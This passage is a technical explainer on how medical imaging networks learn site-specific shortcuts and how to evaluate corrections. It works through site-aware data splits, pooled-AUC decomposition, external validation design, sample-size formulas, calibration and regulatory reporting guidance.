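Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, rebuilt two published detectors, DarkCovidNet and Deep-COVID, and compared them with other networks. They trained every model on a typical early dataset, with COVID-19 images from the GitHub collection and negatives from CheXpert, then tested the models on three outside datasets. The first was a weak test because its positives were later additions to the same GitHub collection. The second came from hospitals in five countries, and the third came from a single hospital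 in Granada, with 426 images of each class.

Haynes and colleagues also covered the lungs in the internal test images with a black box. A detector that still works on these images must be using something other than the lungs. The table gives the AUCs.

| Network | Internal test | Internal test, lungs covered | GitHub and Brazil | Five countries | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.553 | 0.552 | 0.510 |
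| Deep-COVID | 0.989 | 0.910 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.609 |
| DenseNet-121, first trained on photographs | 0.946 | 0.877 | 0.718 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| DenseNet-121, then on NIH radiographs | 0.629 | 0.453 | 0.672 | 0.764 | 0.743 |
| DenseNet-121, then on NIH radiographs and private COVID-19 images | 0.881 | 0.614 | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.772 |

DarkCovidNet scored highest on the internal test but did little better than guessing at outside hospitals. The two networks with earlier training on chest radiographs did best in Granada and on the five-country set, and they lost most of their ability when the box hid the lungs. Haynes and colleagues conclude that such training makes a network less likely to rely on irrelevant cues.

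The last network had an extra advantage because its original developers had trained it on more than 3,000 private COVID-19 images. It still scored only 0.58 to 0.64 on the outside sets until Haynes and colleagues improved it by training it further on data in which source and label matched perfectly. A confounded training set can therefore still improve a network that has already been trained on relevant images.

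A more recent result looks much better. Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, trained a network on four public collections, including the GitHub and NIH images, to distinguish normal lungs, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia. They prepared all the images the same way to reduce shortcuts. The network was 96.8% accurate on the public data and 93.7% accurate on 320 radiographs from a hospital and nearby clinics in Kuwait, where it identified 84 of 89 COVID-19 patients.

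The test in Kuwait was probably easier than those in Granada or Wisconsin. Masoomi and colleagues left out patients with uncertain diagnoses or mixed infections, and more than half of the remaining images were normal. They did not test whether the network used markers, borders or other cues outside the lungs.

They also report a Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, that is inconsistent with their error count. The score is 0.0008 for COVID-19 on the public data, where the network missed 16 COVID-19 patients among 847 images. Each of them must have had a predicted COVID-19 probability of 0.5 or less, so the score could not have been below 0.0047.

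## Splitting the data so that a site shortcut can show

Many of the COVID-19 detectors did almost perfectly on held-out images because those images came from a random split of the training collections. A developer with images from several sites can instead split them so that a network that relies on the site scores worse. These splits need no new data, so developers can use them to test a correction before they approach an outside hospital.

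### Why a random split rewards the shortcut

A random split gives the training and test sets nearly the same mix of hospitals, so the link between site and label is nearly the same in both. A network that predicts a higher probability of disease whenever it recognises a Mount Sinai image therefore performs better on the test set too. A larger test set only measures this inflated performance more precisely.

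Careful developers keep all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, as Zech and colleagues did for both hospitals. This stops a network from scoring well by recognising individual patients. But the test images from Mount Sinai still have the same markers, scanners and pneumonia rate as the training images from Mount Sinai.

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, show how far a random split can mislead. They used a public collection of children's chest radiographs with an official test set of 624 images. They gave a simple classifier the properties of each image file, such as its dimensions, size and compression settings, but none of the pixels. They first tested it by cross-validation within the official training images, dividing them into equal parts called folds and testing on each fold in turn after training on the others.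 The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.992. On the official test set it was 0.496, no better than guessing.

Some teams have merged the two sets and split them again at random, which puts the same file differences into both training and test data. Vangala and colleagues cite two such studies, with accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988. One of their own best networks reached 0.858 on the official test set. The studies also differ in other ways, and the experiment doesn't prove that any network used the file differences.

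### How pooling hospitals inflates the AUC

Because the AUC counts correctly ranked pairs of a diseased and a healthy image, developers can break it down by the sites the two images came from. Let P_i be the number of diseased images from site i, N_j the number of healthy images from site j, and P and N the totals. Let A_ij be the share of pairs ranked correctly when the diseased image comes from site i and the healthy one from site j, with ties counting as half. Then:

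pooled AUC = sum over all i and j of (P_i × N_j) / (P × N) × A_ij

When i and j are the same site, the term is that hospital's ordinary AUC. The other terms compare patients from different hospitals. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) make the same distinction in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*. They argue that comparisons within a hospital matter more, because doctors decide whom to treat among their own patients.

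The pooled test set of Zech and colleagues had 22,062 images from the NIH, 1.2% of them with pneumonia, and 8,388 from Mount Sinai, 34.2% of them with pneumonia. That makes about 265 images with pneumonia and 21,797 without from the NIH, and 2,869 with and 5,519 without from Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues did not publish these four counts. I calculated them from the rounded rates, so the last digits are approximate.

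| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Share of all pairs | Ranked correctly by hospital alone | Ranked correctly by the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% | 1 | About 0.98 or more |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 0.5 | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | 0.5 | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0 | Not known |

Ranking by hospital alone correctly orders all the pairs in the first row, half of those in the next two rows, and none in the last. The AUC is therefore 0.730 + 0.5 × (0.185 + 0.067), or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861.

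For the joint model, pairs within a hospital contribute 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733, or 0.198, to the pooled AUC of 0.931. Pairs from different hospitals contribute the remaining 0.733. They make up 0.748 of all pairs, and 0.733/0.748 is the 98% given earlier.

The single-site models could not learn the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, so comparing them with the jointly trained model helps explain its 98%. The model trained only on NIH images correctly ranked about 79% of the pairs from different hospitals, and the one trained only on Mount Sinai images about 89%. Joint training raised the figure to 98% but hardly changed the AUC within either hospital.

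A successful correction can therefore look like a failure. Suppose the correction brought the joint model back to 89% on pairs from different hospitals without changing how it ranks patients within each hospital. The pooled AUC would still drop from 0.93 to about 0.86.

### Scores for each site and a site-only baseline

The first step is therefore to report the AUC for each site separately. With many sites, a summary is also useful, but it can change considerably with the choice of weights. Van Klaveren and colleagues tested a model that predicts death after brain injury on 2,081 patients at 35 European centres, using the c-index, a version of the AUC for data on survival times. The plain average over the centres was 0.75, while weighting each centre by the precision of its estimate gave 0.84.

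They recommend a random-effects average, which allows for real differences between centres. It weights each centre by 1/(s² + t²), where s² is the sampling variance of that centre's score and t² is the variance of the true scores between centres. The average was 0.77, and the 95% prediction interval for a new centre ran from 0.60 to 0.95. A hospital considering the model would learn more from that interval than from the average. But the method needs many sites, because the interval's half-width is about 2 times the estimated spread with 35 centres but 12.7 times with three.

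Next, the developer calculates the pooled AUC of a site-only baseline, which ignores the images and gives each test image the disease rate of its site in the training data. Zech and colleagues added this calculation after external review of their analysis. Their joint model's AUC of 0.931 should be compared with the baseline's 0.861 rather than with 0.5, the AUC expected by chance.

If every site has the same disease rate, the baseline is 0.5 and recognising the site doesn't help a model predict disease. In the COVID-19 datasets where source and label matched perfectly, the baseline is 1.0, and no split of the data can separate the two. Developers can build similar baselines from the view, the scanner or the department, if these were recorded. Such baselines are useful even for a single hospital, because calculating a separate AUC for each hospital doesn't expose shortcuts based on differences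 between wards within a hospital.

### Holding out one site at a time

A separate AUC for each training hospital doesn't show how the model would do at a new one. To test this, the developer removes all the images from one site, trains and tunes the model on the rest, and tests it on the removed site, then repeats the process for every site.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested two ways of estimating how well a model will perform at a new source. They used 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. Each source took a turn as the new hospital. They used the other four to estimate how a model would perform there, once with random folds and once by leaving out one source at a time. They then trained a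 model on all four, tested it on the fifth and compared the result with both estimates.

The table gives the average error of each AUC estimate, with the standard deviation in brackets. A positive error means the estimate was too optimistic.

| Model | Random folds | One source left out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer network | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
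| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | Under +0.001 (0.045) |
| Boosted decision trees | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) |

Random folds gave overly optimistic estimates for all four models. Leaving out a source removed most of the bias, but for three of the models the error varied slightly more between hospitals. For the residual network, an estimate could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. A slightly pessimistic estimate, like the transformer's, is expected because each trial model is trained on one fewer source than the final model.

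Before they started, Leinonen and colleagues also merged databases from the same institution. Otherwise, a hospital could have been in both the training and the test data under two names.

The method needs at least three sites to expose a site shortcut. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) describes tests on two collections of tissue slides. One collection has two sites, so each classifier is trained on one and tested on the other. A classifier trained at a single site can't learn that disease is more common at one site than another, so this test can't show whether pooling the two would create that shortcut. The other collection has three sites, and each classifier is trained on two of them, so it can learn the shortcut in training and the test at the third site can show the shortcut failing.

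The results should be averaged over sites, not pooled, because a different network produced the scores for each site. Pan, Durak and colleagues (2025), in *Cyst-X*, tested classifiers that grade the cancer risk of pancreatic cysts on MRI scans from seven centres, leaving out one centre at a time. They trained one set of networks on pooled images and another by federated learning, in which the centres share model parameters but not images. The AUC averaged over centres was almost the same for both sets, 0.712 and 0.710, but the AUC for the pooled scores was 0.775 for the first set and 0.624 for the second. Pan and colleagues conclude that scores from different centres may not be comparable.

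Differences between patients can also lower the score at a held-out site. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) reports a gap at four hospitals when each was the held-out site and attributes most of it to these differences.

### Keeping each site in a single fold

Leaving out one hospital at a time is impractical when a collection comes from dozens of hospitals, many with only a few patients. The developer can instead assign whole hospitals to folds, so that no hospital is in both the training and the test data. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) did this in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. They studied over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with more than 20,000 digital tissue slides.

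The first test was whether a network could recognise the hospital that had submitted a slide. The average AUC for telling one hospital from the rest was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical data, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so differences in the recorded patient mix explain little of the slide network's performance. After stain normalization, which adjusts the colours of slides to a common standard, the slide network's average AUC was still above 0.85 for every cancer.

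They also created an artificial signature, using breast cancer slides from a single hospital. They shifted the colours of 23 slides by up to 5% and left another 46 unchanged. A network could pick out the 23 perfectly.

Patients also differed between hospitals. Tumour stage varied significantly for all six cancers, and so did ancestry and hormone receptor status in breast cancer. A network trained to predict any of these could do so more accurately by recognising the hospital.

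Assigning whole hospitals to folds at random could leave one fold with nearly all the positive patients. Howard and colleagues therefore let an optimization program choose the folds. Let m_sc be 1 if hospital s is in fold c and 0 if not, n_sf the number of patients at hospital s in class f (such as mutated or not mutated), and k the number of folds. The program minimizes:

error = sum over all f and c of (sum over s of m_sc × n_sf − sum over s of n_sf / k)²

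Each hospital must be in exactly one fold. The first sum inside the brackets is the number of patients of class f in fold c, and the second is the number there would be if that class were divided evenly among the folds.

Suppose four hospitals have 30, 5, 15 and 10 positive patients and 10, 35, 25 and 10 negative ones, and the developer wants two folds. An even division would put 30 positives and 40 negatives in each. Pairing the first two hospitals gives one fold with 35 positives and 45 negatives and another with 25 positives and 35 negatives. Each of the four counts is off by 5, so the error, which is the sum of the squared differences, is 4 × 25, or 100. Pairing the first hospital with the third gives an error of 500. The program would choose the first arrangement because it has the smallest error possible.

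Howard and colleagues used three folds and trained networks to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours. They compared ordinary folds, balanced for the feature but not separated by hospital, with the site-preserving folds. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average with the site-preserving folds, and individual results ranged from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. With ordinary folds, the networks could predict 56 of the features better than chance. With site-preserving folds, the AUC was lower for 51 of those 56, and the networks could no longer detect 20.

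| Feature and cancer | Ordinary folds | Site-preserving folds |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung (squamous cell) | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Three years without progression, lung (squamous cell) | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing tumour type, colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Features that pathologists can see under the microscope, such as tumour grade and the main types of breast cancer, mostly remained detectable. So did several mutations, including BRAF in colorectal cancer. With stain normalization or random colour changes during training, accuracy still fell for most features, but fewer became undetectable (17.5% to 26.8%, compared with 35.7% without either method).

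The breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago, the only hospital where most patients had African ancestry, gave more direct evidence of a shortcut. Networks trained with ordinary folds wrongly predicted African ancestry there more often than networks trained without Chicago slides. The comparison covered only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

Factors other than shortcut use can contribute to the average fall of 0.069. Site-preserving folds leave the network with fewer hospitals to learn from, and Howard and colleagues note that patients and slide preparation differ between hospitals. A real biological association could also disappear if it exists at only one hospital. Some of the mutations were rare, so chance may explain part of the fall for those. The folds were also badly unbalanced for seven features, all in colorectal cancer.

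Howard and colleagues recommend reporting how the outcome varies between hospitals and, if it does vary, never training and testing on data from the same hospital. They still regard external validation as the gold standard, because a whole collection can have its own signature. *Morphological Prototyping for Unsupervised Slide Representation Learning in Computational Pathology* (2024) follows both recommendations, using site-based folds in TCGA and also testing on two other collections.

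Developers can also use standard software to build such folds, but the result may depend on the random seed. For this reason, *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (2026), a study of gene activity in TCGA, repeats the whole analysis with four more assignments of sites to folds. It lists cancers with data from only one site separately, because such a split can't test them.

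### Estimating outside performance without outside data

A developer with data from only one hospital can't use any of these splits, but could simulate several sites instead. *Bridging the Generalisation Gap* (2025) describes artificial patient records from eight invented sites, some of them held out. As the differences between sites grew, complex models lost more accuracy at the held-out sites than a linear model did, and ordinary cross-validation did not fully reveal this loss. A developer can use such a simulation to compare types of model, but not to test whether a particular trained network uses a real hospital's signature.

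Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a method that works on the developer's own data. They randomly shuffle the pixels within each image, as Dack and Dai did, so that only the mix of light and dark remains, and train a second network on the shuffled images. They assume that anything this network learns is a shortcut that won't work elsewhere, and subtract it:

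estimated outside AUC = internal AUC − AUC on shuffled images + 0.5

For a network trained on MIMIC-CXR and NIH radiographs together, the internal AUC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUC was 0.68, so the estimated external AUC was 0.67. The actual AUC on CheXpert was 0.69. Ong Ly and colleagues tested the method on 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, including radiographs, CT scans, electrocardiograms, lung sounds and doctors' notes. For sounds and text, they shuffled the order of the data instead of pixels.

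| Training data | Outside data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Public COVID-19 radiographs | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic lung CT | Radiotherapy planning CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
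| German electrocardiograms | Russian electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the internal AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate 0.04 too low. The estimate was most useful where the internal AUC was badly inflated, as with COVID-19. In the two comparisons where models were trained on CheXpert alone, the uncorrected internal AUC was more accurate than the estimate.

The largest error, 0.18, was for electrocardiograms. The network trained on shuffled data still had an AUC of 0.60 on shuffled recordings from the outside hospital, so some of the signal that the formula subtracted was also predictive there. The same can happen with radiographs when disease changes the overall brightness, and the estimate is then too low.

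The estimate can also be too high. Shuffling destroys the anatomy, but it also destroys shortcuts that depend on shape or position, so the formula doesn't subtract those shortcuts. Dack and Dai's network became much worse at identifying which collection an image came from when the images were shuffled, which suggests that shuffling removes much of the site signature. The estimate will also be too high if the network is poorly trained on shuffled images, because it will miss shortcuts that remain in them.

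The formula uses only the training hospital's data, so it gives the same result for every outside hospital and can't account for differences in labels or patients there. Ong Ly and colleagues found an AUC of 0.73 for a MIMIC-CXR network on CheXpert, whereas Rafferty and Rajan's network did little better than guessing on CheXpert.

The method is especially risky for judging a correction. If a correction gave every image the same mix of light and dark, the shuffled images would contain nothing to learn, and the shuffled AUC would be 0.5. The formula would then return the internal AUC unchanged, even if the corrected network still relied on the shape of the laterality marker.

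## Setting up a test at outside hospitals

Developers have to run a corrected model on images from a new hospital to find out whether the correction works there. Many teams skip this step even for ordinary models, and those that do it usually find that the model does worse there.

### How often developers test outside, and what they find

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies from 2015 to early 2021 that tested networks on both internal and external data. Of the 86 networks, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data, 42 (49%) by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 21 (24%) by at least 0.10. No characteristic of the studies predicted the size of the loss. The external test sets were typically smaller than the internal ones. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a network scores higher on external data,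 because the test set may include training images or the patients may be unrepresentative.

A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found smaller losses. It covered six CT and MRI studies from 2022 to mid-2025. Four reported AUC for both internal and external tests, with a median loss of about 0.03. A network for detecting neck fractures kept its sensitivity (85% internally, 86% externally), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older trauma patients. Six studies are too few to show that networks have become more robust.

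How often teams test externally depends on the field. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found external testing in 40 of 213 studies. Most of those 40 used another public dataset, sometimes just a different year's edition of the same benchmark. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* (2026) found external testing in 11 of 40 studies, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026) found it in 2 of 61.

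*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share of studies with external validation, 69 of 91 published in 2025. But its search terms included "external validation" and "generalizability", which favoured such studies.

All these losses reflect shortcuts as well as differences in patients, labels and scanners, so a test of a correction needs to separate the correction's effect from the effects of those differences.

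### Freezing the model and choosing the hospitals

The team first freezes everything that turns an image into a decision: the network's parameters, the image preparation, the cut-off and any formula that converts scores into probabilities. If the developers adjust the strength of the correction after seeing the outside hospital's scores, they have tuned the model on that hospital, and the test is no longer external. Some corrections need images from the new hospital, for instance to match its colours to a standard. In that case the team freezes the correction procedure, states how many local images it needs, and tests it on patients whose images were not used for the correction.

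The outside hospitals should differ from the training hospitals in scanner make, patient mix and country. Pooch and colleagues found that the same model can perform well at one hospital and fail at another, so testing at a single hospital is rarely enough. Yet among the 20 best-reported externally tested studies in *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (2025), 12 used only one outside centre.

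At least one test group should also consist of patients for whom the suspected shortcut would give the wrong answer. For a pneumothorax detector that may have learned to find chest drains, the team needs patients with untreated collapsed lungs, who don't yet have drains.

The team running the test also has to check that none of the outside images were used in training. Public collections contain images copied from one another, and someone else may already have used the outside images to pretrain the network.

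### Matching the labels and checking the images

The team writes a rule for what counts as disease before anyone sees a score. For pneumonia, the team must decide whether a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia is enough, as it was at Mount Sinai, or whether the diagnosis needs other evidence. Readers who don't know the model's output then apply the rule to a random sample from every hospital. If the existing labels differ from the readers' labels more often at one hospital than at another, part of any difference in performance may come from the labels.

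Someone also has to look at the images, because the information stored with them is unreliable. Hospitals store radiographs in a format called DICOM, with a header that describes each image. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checked a header field that should give the view and found that it did so in only 56.5% of 22,274 files. In 2.9% of those, anyone relying on the field would have mistaken a side view for a frontal one.

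The AutoQC software can do part of the checking. On images from outside its development data, it removed all the printed text from 88.5% of images, and another 8.9% had none. It wrongly painted over part of the lungs in about 0.5% of images. It flagged only 34% of poor-quality images, mostly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels.

Removing text from images is itself a correction, so if the team cleans the outside images only for the corrected model, the effect of the cleaning will be mistaken for the effect of the rest of the correction. Both models should receive the same images, prepared the same way. The team should also set its criteria for excluding images in advance, because leaving out doubtful cases, as Masoomi and colleagues did in Kuwait, makes the test easier.

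### Comparing four scores

The basic comparison tests both the uncorrected and the corrected model internally and externally, which gives four scores. These invented AUCs show why all four are needed.

| Model | Internal test | External test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| With correction A | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| With correction B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

Correction A nearly closes the gap between the two tests, but only by making the model worse at the training hospitals, so patients at the new hospital gain nothing. Correction B leaves a larger gap but is clearly better for those patients. The main result should therefore be the difference between the corrected and uncorrected models at the outside hospital. The same difference at the training hospitals shows any performance lost there. If there are several training hospitals, the team should calculate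 the internal AUC within each one.

The same team has to train the corrected and uncorrected models on the same images and tune them with equal effort. A published score from another group is a poor substitute for training the uncorrected model, because the groups may differ in image size, network or labels. If the correction discards images to balance the data, the team should also remove the same number of images, chosen at random, from the uncorrected model's training set. Otherwise, any drop in performance from training on fewer images would look like an effect of the correction.

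The starting parameters and the order of the images in training are also partly random, so two runs of the same recipe give somewhat different networks. A team therefore can't tell from a single run of each model whether a gain of 0.01 comes from the correction or from chance. If the team trains five pairs of models and the gain varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the 95% interval for the average gain extends about 0.012 either side, which is still too wide to distinguish a gain of 0.01 from zero. The team should report all the runs, since picking the one with the best external score amounts to tuning on the outside hospital.

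A fifth score shows how much improvement was possible. The team trains a reference model of the same type on images from the outside hospital and tests it on other patients there. In the data of Zech and colleagues, the NIH-trained model had an AUC of 0.695 at Mount Sinai and the model trained at Mount Sinai had 0.802. A correction had about 0.107 to recover, and the share it recovers is:

share recovered = (corrected − uncorrected) / (reference − uncorrected)

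with all three AUCs measured at the outside hospital. A corrected NIH model that reached 0.75 at Mount Sinai would have recovered about half.

The reference model learned from the local labels and may use local shortcuts, such as the difference between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department, so its score can overstate what a model could achieve from signs of disease alone. Its score can also be lower than the best achievable, particularly if the outside hospital has few training images. For example, the MIMIC-CXR model of Pooch and colleagues beat two local models. Where the reference model barely beats the uncorrected model, the formula is useless because small errors in the AUCs greatly change the result.

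### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a correction works comes in three grades, depending on the images in the test.

| Grade | Test images | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test only | Held-out images from the training sites | The correction did little harm where the shortcut still works |
| Reversed-correlation test | Known sites or groups, with the link between shortcut and label removed or turned round | The model relies less on that shortcut |
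| External test | A site that played no part in training or tuning | The model performs well at that site |

A reversed-correlation test exposes the shortcut directly, as Dhont and colleagues' test did for COVID-19 detectors, but it covers only the shortcuts that somebody thought of. An external test includes differences between hospitals that nobody has identified. However, it can't show which of those differences the correction dealt with, and it can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital.

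Testing on an outside hospital's data complements testing on data in which the cue is no longer linked to the label. A team can sometimes combine the two by removing that link within the outside hospital's data. Leaving out one site at a time counts as an external test only if the team doesn't use the results to choose between corrections.

The grade is based on the kind of test, not its precision, so a reversed-correlation test on thousands of patients may be more informative than an external test on a few dozen.

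### How many patients the test needs

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used approximation for the standard error (SE) of an AUC in 1982. If A is the AUC, P the number of diseased images and N the number of healthy ones:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (N − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (P × N)

Q1 is the probability that two random diseased images both score higher than one random healthy image, and the approximation sets it to A/(2 − A). Q2 is the probability that one random diseased image scores higher than both of two random healthy images, and the approximation sets it to 2A²/(1 + A).

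At Indiana, the joint model of Zech and colleagues had an AUC of 0.815 on 39 images with pneumonia and 3,768 without. Q1 is 0.688, Q2 is 0.732 and the standard error is 0.042. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC, from about 0.73 to 0.90, a width of 0.16. Zech and colleagues published a slightly narrower interval, 0.745 to 0.885, with a width of 0.14. Under either interval, the result is compatible with a true AUC of 0.76 or 0.87.

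Adding healthy images would not have helped. As N grows, SE² approaches (Q2 − A²)/P, or 0.0677/P, so with 39 positives the standard error stays at 0.042 even if the hospital supplies a million healthy radiographs. An interval of plus or minus 0.02 requires a standard error of 0.0102, which takes roughly 650 positives (0.0677/0.0102²). At Indiana's pneumonia rate of 1%, finding that many would take about 63,000 radiographs.

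A team can avoid processing that many by taking every positive image and a random sample of the healthy ones. The same precision takes about 1,760 images if half are positive, although finding 880 positives takes an even larger archive. This selection doesn't bias the AUC, but it distorts calibration and the share of flagged patients who are sick, so the team has to weight the healthy images back to their true frequency when calculating those two.

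Comparing two models takes fewer patients if both models read the same images. The standard error of the difference is:

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

Here r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates. It is usually positive, because a sample with many faint pneumonias lowers both scores, and this shared error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. With two separate groups of patients, r is zero, and measuring the difference to within 0.02 takes about 1,300 positives in each group. When both estimates use the same images, it takes about 650 positives if r is 0.5 and 260 if r is 0.8.

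The team can estimate r from its internal test but should plan with a lower value, because a correction that changes the scores a lot makes the two models' scores less correlated. For the final analysis, DeLong's test, which Zech and colleagues used, estimates the correlation from the data. Only more training runs can reduce the variation between runs. Pairing also does not help with measuring the gap between internal and external scores, because those scores come from different patients.

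### Cut-offs and calibration

A hospital that installs a model also uses its cut-off, so the test has to use the cut-off fixed at the training hospitals. Suppose a well-calibrated model has an AUC of 0.815, and its log-odds follow bell curves of equal width for sick and healthy patients. A cut-off that catches 90% of the sick patients at the training hospitals correctly clears about 50% of the healthy ones. Now suppose an unfamiliar site signature at a new hospital causes the model to give every patient a quarter of the correct odds. The AUC is still 0.815, but the old cut-off now catches only 58% of the sick patients while clearing 86% of the healthy ones.

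In Zech and colleagues' study, false alarms were far more common at Indiana than in the pooled test set. Of the patients the joint model flagged, 27.9% had pneumonia in the pooled test set but only 1.3% did at Indiana, where pneumonia was rarer and specificity was lower (23.0% versus 70.6%). Because the cut-off was reset on each test set, the results don't show how many cases the model would have missed with a cut-off set elsewhere.

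Sensitivity needs its own sample size calculation. The joint model detected 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 86.5% to 99.9%. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 3 percentage points, a team needs about 380 positive cases.

The team also has to check calibration, both on average and across the range of predicted risks. Few studies do this on outside data. Of the 91 studies that Sulaimanov and colleagues reviewed, 28 reported calibration, and only 21 of those assessed it externally.

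In the invented example, the new hospital could repair the model by multiplying all the odds by four. That takes some labelled local images but no change to the network. The team should therefore report test results for the corrected and uncorrected models, both as delivered and after the same local adjustment, fitted on patients outside the test set. If the uncorrected model, once adjusted, does as well as the corrected one, the hospital doesn't need the correction.

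The team should record all these choices in a protocol before the test: the main measure, the smallest gain that would matter, the cut-off, the subgroups and the number of training runs. Without a protocol, a team that calculates several measures at several hospitals can nearly always find a comparison that favours its correction.

### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

The guideline for studies of diagnostic AI already covers much of this. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or changed 18 items in an older checklist after consulting more than 240 people. Under the guideline, authors should name the imaging devices, explain how they chose the sample size, and distinguish cut-offs they set in advance from those they explored afterwards. They should also describe how an external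 dataset differs from the training data, give confidence intervals, and say where to find the protocol and registration.

A checklist can't make authors do everything it lists. In one team's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, filled in for an AI test based on sound, the rows for sample size, registration and protocol are blank. The checklist also has no item for the uncorrected version of a corrected model, so a study can satisfy STARD-AI without showing that its correction had any effect.

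Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, assessed 16 guidance documents specific to imaging and found that none fully covers development, validation, clinical use and later monitoring. They suggest combining several.

The US Food and Drug Administration published non-binding draft guidance in January 2025 on what manufacturers should submit for AI devices. It recommends that a device's labelling describe the study sites, the sample size and the performance criteria set in advance. It also recommends confidence intervals for every performance estimate, results for each operating point and, in general, separate results by geographic site and imaging equipment. A site-by-site breakdown would expose an inflated pooled AUC.

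*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), final guidance issued that August, covers device changes that manufacturers plan in advance. For an outside test, each changed version is a new model, so results for the frozen version don't automatically apply to it. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that more guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

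The public records of devices already on the market often contain too little information to judge how the devices would perform at a new hospital. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's documents for 903 devices, three-quarters of them in radiology. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there was none for 218, and left this unclear for the other 180. They gave an AUC for only 82. By December 2025 the number of devices had grown to 1,357, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) could link only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial.

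## Resampling to vary the link between site and disease

Hospitals differ in many ways, but resampling changes only how often the disease occurs at each site. The team draws from existing images from two or more hospitals so that the disease is equally common at every site, or far more common at one than at another. It then plots the model's performance against the strength of the link between site and disease. In the most extreme version, the link is reversed, as in Dhont and colleagues' test of COVID-19 detectors.

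### Resampling the training set or the test set

Resampling the training set shows whether a training method learns a site shortcut when site and disease are linked in the data. The team trains a new model at each strength of the link and tests every model on the same balanced images. If the score stays level as the link gets stronger, the method isn't using the site. To judge a correction, the team plots the score against the strength of the link, with and without the correction. This takes many training runs, and all the training sets need to be the same size and have the same overall disease rate.

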